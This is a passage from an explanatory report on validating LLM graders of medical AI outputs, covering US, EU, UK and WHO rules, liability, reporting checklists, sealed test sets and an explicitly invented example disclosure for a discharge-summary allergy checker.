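| Question | Is this medication answer safe to release? | How often do the new tool's summaries leave out an allergy? |
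| Context of use | Blocks or releases answers to adult outpatients, in English, with no human check | Scores 10,000 stored summaries, 500 of which clinicians also label |
| Model influence | High, because no other check exists | Lower, because clinicians' labels correct the estimate |
| Decision consequence | Severe, since a missed overdose reaches a patient | Potentially severe, since an unsafe tool could reach many hospitals |
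| Most important evidence | Miss rate for dangerous answers | Accuracy of the corrected estimate |

The method is useful because it matches the evidence to the grader's actual role. When harm is rare, the corrected estimate depends mostly on the clinicians' labels, so the test grader has little influence on it even though it graded nearly all the outputs.

A company could also try to reduce the live grader's influence on paper by having a clinician approve each verdict. This would do little to reduce its actual influence if the clinician usually agreed, as officers at Penda often did even when the advice was harmful.

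### Transparency in American health records

A separate federal rule covers the software in which clinicians read patient records. Since January 2025 it has required developers of certified record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they tested each tool and how well it performed. The rule counts software that outputs an "evaluation" as such a tool. A grader that shows clinicians a verdict inside the record could fall under the rule if the record company supplies it, though the rule was written with tools that assess patients, rather than text, in mind.

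In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements for AI. A hospital that wants the information should therefore require it by contract rather than rely on the rule.

The record rule applies to developers rather than hospitals. A 2024 civil rights rule required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to find and reduce discrimination in the tools that support patient care. A hospital could show such an effort for its grader by running a demographic test of the kind described earlier.

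### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation and AI Act can both apply to graders. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a device that needs such an assessment, or a safety component of one.

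The live grader would probably qualify either way, because its verdicts determine which medication advice people see and its failure could endanger them. Selling it as a separate add-on might not change this, because guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), also covers medical device accessories. The test grader has no medical purpose of its own, so the high-risk duties would apply to the product it tests.

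Those duties still affect how a company may use the test grader. The Act requires developers to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The test data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The duty of care over data extends to labelling, so if a grader supplied the labels, the developer is responsible for its mistakes. The developer must also state the system's accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use, and keep technical documentation and automatic logs.

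Human oversight is the hardest duty to meet for the live grader. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. An overseer who sees only the answers the grader releases can't override its decision to block one. Hospitals, as users of the system, must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

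The AI Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest, and in December 2025 it proposed leaving most of the duties to device law instead. Manufacturers should check the current consolidated text for the date. Those that are ready by August 2, 2027 will meet either deadline.

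The Medical Device Regulation already applies in full to new devices. As Philipp and colleagues note, it requires a clinical evaluation based on sufficient clinical evidence. European guidance from 2020 divides the evidence for software into three parts: a valid link between the output and the patient's condition, technical performance, and clinical performance. A grader's scores could support the evidence of technical performance, but could not replace evidence that the product achieves its purpose for patients in normal use. The FDA used a similar division in its guidance on evaluating medical software, but withdrew that guidance on January 7, 2026, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports.

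A hospital that builds its own device can avoid the outside assessment if nothing on the market meets its patients' needs and it keeps the device in-house. It must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements and document how it does so. Some German hospitals might build such devices with open-weight models.

### The United Kingdom and the WHO

Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 bind manufacturers, and how they apply depends on a product's intended purpose, as under the European rules. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, runs a programme called AI Airlock in which companies and officials work on the problems of testing AI devices. A national commission set up in September 2025 is advising the agency on a new framework, but neither the commission nor AI Airlock creates any duties yet.

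In England, two older clinical safety standards may matter more to a hospital. DCB0129 applies to suppliers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log and a safety case, which a qualified clinician must oversee, whether or not the software is a medical device. A grader that checks discharge summaries would therefore need a safety argument much like the one Clegg and colleagues propose.

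The World Health Organization's guidance on large multimodal models, first published in January 2024, is not binding. It recommends that governments require independent audits once these models are widely used, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Auditors could use a grading model for some of the reading, but a score from the developer's own grader would hardly be independent.

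### Who is liable when a grader misses something?

No federal statute in the United States deals specifically with cases where the live grader passes an overdose and a patient is harmed. Courts would apply state law on malpractice and defective products, and could consider the liability of the company that made the assistant, the company that made the grader and the hospital that chose the settings.

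*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors, commenting on FDA's paper, asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is strong for a grader built into the product but weaker for one that a hospital has added, given its own rubric and tested on its own records.

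The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026, covers products sold after that date. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, without proof of negligence. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include a company that supplies a grader for someone else's device. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, so a patient's lawyers could use a validation study that found a 10% miss rate, but a company would also have difficulty defending its failure to do a study.

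The table sets out which of these documents create duties.

| Document | Status | Whom it binds | Does it mention graders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law and quality system regulation | In force | Device makers | By implication |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Final, January 2026 | Nobody | By implication |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final, August 2025 | Nobody | By implication |
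| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, January 2025 | Nobody | By implication |
| FDA framework for AI in drug decisions | Draft, January 2025 | Nobody | By implication |
| FDA paper on generative AI devices | Discussion only | Nobody | Yes, as adjudicators |
| US transparency rule for health records | Applied from January 2025, removal proposed | Developers of certified systems | By implication |
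| EU AI Act | In force, device duties phased in | Developers and users | By implication |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Manufacturers, and hospitals that make devices | By implication |
| EU device group's guidance on the AI Act | Published 2025 | Nobody | By implication |
| EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due December 9, 2026 | Manufacturers, through national law | By implication |
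| UK Medical Devices Regulations | In force | Manufacturers | By implication |
| English clinical safety standards | In force | Suppliers and health organisations | By implication |
| WHO guidance on large multimodal models | Advice | Nobody | By implication |

### Do graders need rules of their own?

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that much of what FDA describes is familiar, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation amount to the verification and validation that device makers already have to do. FDA's suggestions for testing before sale seem to fit existing processes, but its ideas for monitoring after sale may need new legal powers. On this view, a language model used to grade another is test equipment, and the device maker has to show that it works.

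Industry groups also worry about rules that reach too far. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks FDA not to treat software as a device if it falls outside the legal definition. There is also a practical reason to be cautious about setting fixed numerical limits for graders, because the most detailed set available, MedJUDGE's, is still provisional.

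A grader differs from other test equipment in ways that general duties don't address. It may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it grades, and its supplier can change it overnight. A company can also satisfy a general duty to validate by reporting high agreement and leaving out the miss rate.

FDA could probably close most of this gap for device makers by adding a few sentences to existing guidance. It could ask for the grader's miss rate on cases labelled by clinicians, and for independent clinical evidence whenever a grader was used to select an update. Neither would require a new device category or a universal pass mark.

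Guidance to device makers wouldn't apply to an American hospital that adds its own grader to a note-writing tool that device law doesn't cover. The English safety standards, if they applied there, would require the hospital to argue in writing that the grader is safe enough for its purpose. FDA's paper wouldn't require this, even if it became policy unchanged.

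## What has to be disclosed about a grader?

A hospital can't argue in writing that a grader is safe if it doesn't know which model produced the scores or what instructions the model received. Published studies often leave this out. The MedJUDGE review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 40% of studies gave no prompt template and six gave no credentials for their experts. Commercial graders may be worse documented. Several software companies now offer them ready-made, but the review notes that healthcare versions rarely come with published agreement figures or bias tests.

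### What a validation report should contain

Each missing item can hide a particular error.

| What to report | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| Intended use | A hospital uses a grader on children's summaries after a test on adults' |
| Exact model version and test dates | The provider has replaced the model since the test |
| Full prompt and rubric | The rubric leaves out the most dangerous fault |
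| Settings, such as temperature (how much randomness the model uses) | The grader runs differently in daily use |
| Number of repeat runs, and how often verdicts changed | The published result is the best of several runs |
| Source of the test cases | The errors were planted and easy to catch |
| Experts' number, specialties and credentials | Students set the standard for specialist advice |
| Agreement between experts | The experts barely agreed, so matching them proves little |
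| Results by criterion, severity and patient group | A good average conceals missed overdoses, or worse results for some patients |
| Known failures | Staff rely on the grader for a fault that its developer knows it misses |
| Model families of the grader and the graded model | Self-preference raised the scores |
| Who paid for, designed and ran the test | A company chose cases that suited its product |

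The Essen audit shows why separate results for each criterion matter. Pakull and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement between graders and experts on nursing summaries of 0.69 to 0.86 with all criteria pooled, but only 0.45 to 0.68 for accuracy alone.

MedQADE, the German flashcard benchmark, is a good example of how to disclose the technical items. Philipp and colleagues requested two graders under names ending in "latest", but their appendix gives the version behind each name and the time each run finished. They also print the full grading prompt, which allows readers to suspect that its wording discouraged abstention. Because they report the settings, readers can also see a small inconsistency, though it may not matter. Philipp and colleagues write that they chose the lowest available reasoning setting for each grader, but the appendix lists a reasoning budget of 256 tokens (word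 fragments) for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader and 0 for the same model when it answered the questions.

Researchers cannot know or control every detail of a grader that runs on a closed model. Li, Akhtar and colleagues point out that providers of these models add hidden instructions, update models without notice, and sometimes no longer let users control basic settings. A report on such a grader should state which details the provider withheld.

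### Do existing checklists cover graders?

Philipp and colleagues state that no established design-specific checklist directly applied to MedQADE, because it was not a clinical trial, a diagnostic accuracy study or a prediction model for patients. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known general checklist, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. It covers much of the table above, including the model version, prompts, settings, assessors' qualifications and agreement, funding, and access to data and code.

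TRIPOD-LLM works less well when the grader is used only to evaluate another model. Its main items on versions and settings then apply most naturally to the graded model, and the closest item for the grader covers the "characteristics of any models involved in labelling". Another item covers how well a measure correlates with human evaluation, where applicable. But no item specifically requires the grader's miss rate for harmful outputs, its relation to the graded model, or tests for the effects of answer order and length. Pakull and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, but they found their graders' preference for model-written text through additional tests of their own.

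The items on study protocols and registration also apply only to evaluations in healthcare settings. A researcher who tests a grader on stored summaries could therefore complete the checklist without disclosing whether a protocol existed, and readers couldn't tell whether the researcher set the pass mark before or after seeing the results. Gallifant and colleagues stress that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality, so a complete report can still describe a poor grader.

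Two documents from 2026 deal with graders directly. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) is a 24-item checklist for studies of medical summaries. Under the checklist, studies that use a grader should report its model and version, its full prompts and its agreement with people. An optional item covers the pattern of the grader's disagreements with experts and its stability across runs. The checklist has no item on self-preference, miss rates or funding. The 11 experts who agreed on it all work in one country and have not yet tested it on published papers.

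*LLJ Cards* (2026) is a set of documentation forms for graders in any field. The forms include the model's family, version, size and date of access, the final prompt, and the function that turns the model's output into a score. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of graders that assess AI's performance at different jobs, adds a test in which researchers report how many outputs pass at a range of possible pass marks. This would reveal a grader that ranks summaries correctly but passes too many.

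A hospital testing a discharge-summary grader could combine *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* with *LLJ Cards* and add miss rates, bias tests and funding. But a better checklist will help only if researchers use it, and Khoruzhaya and colleagues found that 211 of the 216 publications they reviewed did not refer to any reporting standard.

### A record for every grade

A validation report describes how a grader performed in a test. To investigate a single mistake, staff also need to know how the grader reached that verdict.

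Pakull and colleagues propose storing each grade with its model version, prompt, random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices) and time. Their proposal relies on FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard hospitals use to exchange health records. FHIR divides a record into units called resources, such as a patient, a prescription or a document. Its Provenance resource describes where other data came from, so it could hold these four details for every grade.

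Suppose a grader passes a discharge summary that omits a penicillin allergy, and a pharmacist notices the omission days later. Staff look up the model and prompt and run the grader again on the same input. If it passes the summary again, the fault is probably repeatable, and they can search for other summaries with the same problem. If it now flags the omission, the first verdict may have been a random error, or something may have changed since the first run.

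The four proposed fields are not quite enough for this. Staff also need the exact summary and notes the grader received, because the allergy may have been missing from the notes on Monday. The record should also include the verdict and the name of anyone who overruled it. The verdict has to be saved because a seed doesn't guarantee the same answer from a closed model. Because this record contains patient information, it needs the same protection as the rest of the patient's file.

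### Secret tests, prompts and patient records

Full disclosure can make later graders harder to test. If a hospital publishes its test cases with the experts' verdicts, developers may train later models on them, even by accident, and a new grader could then do well by recalling the verdicts. Researchers call this problem contamination. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), a 44-item checklist from an international panel, covers it.

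Philipp and colleagues have put their questions and the physicians' labels in a closed archive that journal reviewers can ask to see. They will make the archive public when the paper is published. Anyone will then be able to check their analysis, but high scores by later models will be harder to trust.

A sealed test set avoids this. An independent body keeps the cases and labels, runs the grader on its own computers and publishes only the results and a few sample cases to show what the test involves. If the grader is available only through its provider's service, the contract must forbid the provider from keeping the cases or training on them.

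The body should also limit the number of attempts and publish how many were made. In the 59-output test described earlier, a grader that misses 5% of harmful outputs has about a 5% chance of passing. If a company submitted 20 such graders and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 63%.

Companies that regard their prompts as trade secrets can still show the full prompt to an auditor and to hospitals that sign a confidentiality agreement. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. A hospital with access to the prompt could then confirm that it is using the version the auditor examined. The rubric should be public, because without it nobody can tell what a score of 90% means.

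Patient records usually have to stay private. Pakull and colleagues publish their prompts and settings but share the underlying Essen data only on request, with ethics committee approval and a data use agreement. Other researchers can repeat the method on their own texts, but they need the Essen data to check the published figures. An auditor could check those figures inside the hospital. Results for very small patient groups might identify someone, so researchers may need to merge some groups before publication.

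### Who should run the test?

A company that sells a summarising tool has an interest in a lenient grader. It can influence the result by choosing easy cases, sympathetic experts or a favourable measure, even if every number it reports is correct. The same company can also fill several roles, as OpenAI did with HealthBench when it created the benchmark, supplied the grader and scored its own models. But OpenAI also published physicians' labels, which allowed outside researchers to repeat its measurement of the grader's agreement with physicians.

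A company can reasonably pay for a test if someone else chooses the cases, holds the labels and analyses the results. The contract should let the testers publish whatever they find. Otherwise, the company could commission several tests and release only the best.

Gallifant and colleagues expect assurance labs, such as those of the Coalition for Health AI and the health-record software company Epic, to help produce and verify documentation for clinical AI. Epic's lab would have a conflict of interest if it tested Epic's own products. The outside audit that MedJUDGE requires in its highest risk tier covers only the bias tests. Extending the audit to the miss rate would make sense, because a seller has more reason to understate that figure than any other.

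### What to tell clinicians and patients

Clinicians need to know what the grader checked, what it did not check, and whether a person has read the text. A notice might read: "An automated check found no drug allergies missing from this summary. It did not check doses. No clinician has reviewed the summary." A green tick would be shorter, but a busy doctor could take it to mean the whole summary is correct.

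The full report should give both the grader's miss rate and the share of passed outputs that are still harmful. In the earlier workload example, the seller could truthfully advertise that 99.75% of passed outputs were safe, even though the grader missed 10% of harmful outputs and 98% of all outputs were safe before grading.

Neither TRIPOD-LLM nor *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* covers what to tell patients. Whatever the law requires, a patient who receives an AI-written summary should be told that AI wrote it, whether a clinician read it, and whom to contact about a mistake. The label "Checked by AI" doesn't replace this information, and patients may take it to mean a second opinion when the check covered only one kind of error.

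### An invented disclosure

The models, people and results in this example are all invented.

| Item | Disclosure for a discharge-summary grader |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Flags English summaries from adult medical wards that omit a recorded drug allergy. A pharmacist checks every flagged summary before release. Not for children's wards or for checking doses |
| Grader | Larch 70B, version 2.1, run on the hospital's own computers |
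| Graded model | Tarn Summary 4, from a different company and model family |
| Prompt and rubric | Version 6, published in full. The team developed them on 200 separate summaries |
| Settings | Temperature 0, one run per summary |
| Test | September 7 to 18, 2026. Pharmacists read summaries in order of discharge until they had found 153 real omissions, which took 3,212 summaries, each from a different patient with a recorded allergy |
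| Experts | Two hospital pharmacists with 8 and 15 years' experience, who worked separately and did not see the grader's verdicts. Kappa was 0.93, and a third pharmacist settled 19 disagreements |
| Limits set in advance | At most 3 of 153 omissions missed, and at most 10% of complete summaries flagged |
| Missed omissions | 2 of 153 (1.3%). The true rate is below about 4.1% with 95% confidence |
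| False alarms | 214 of 3,059 complete summaries (7.0%, 95% interval 6.1% to 8.0%) |
| Results by source | Missed 0 of 118 allergies in the record's allergy list, and 2 of 35 that appeared only in free-text notes |
| Results by patient group | Missed 1 of 84 for women and 1 of 69 for men. Too few omissions to compare ethnic groups |
| Repeat runs | Two further runs changed the verdict on 13 summaries (0.4%) |
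| Known failures | Can miss allergies when the notes don't name the drug, such as "rash with antibiotics" |
| Funding and independence | The hospital paid. A university statistics group ran the test and was free to publish any result. Neither model's maker saw the cases |
| Access to data | Auditors may examine the cases at the hospital under a data use agreement |

This grader meets both limits, but the results by source show a possible weakness. Just 35 cases involved allergies that appear only in free-text notes, so the true miss rate for these could be as high as 17%. A hospital that records many allergies this way should test more of those cases before relying on the grader.
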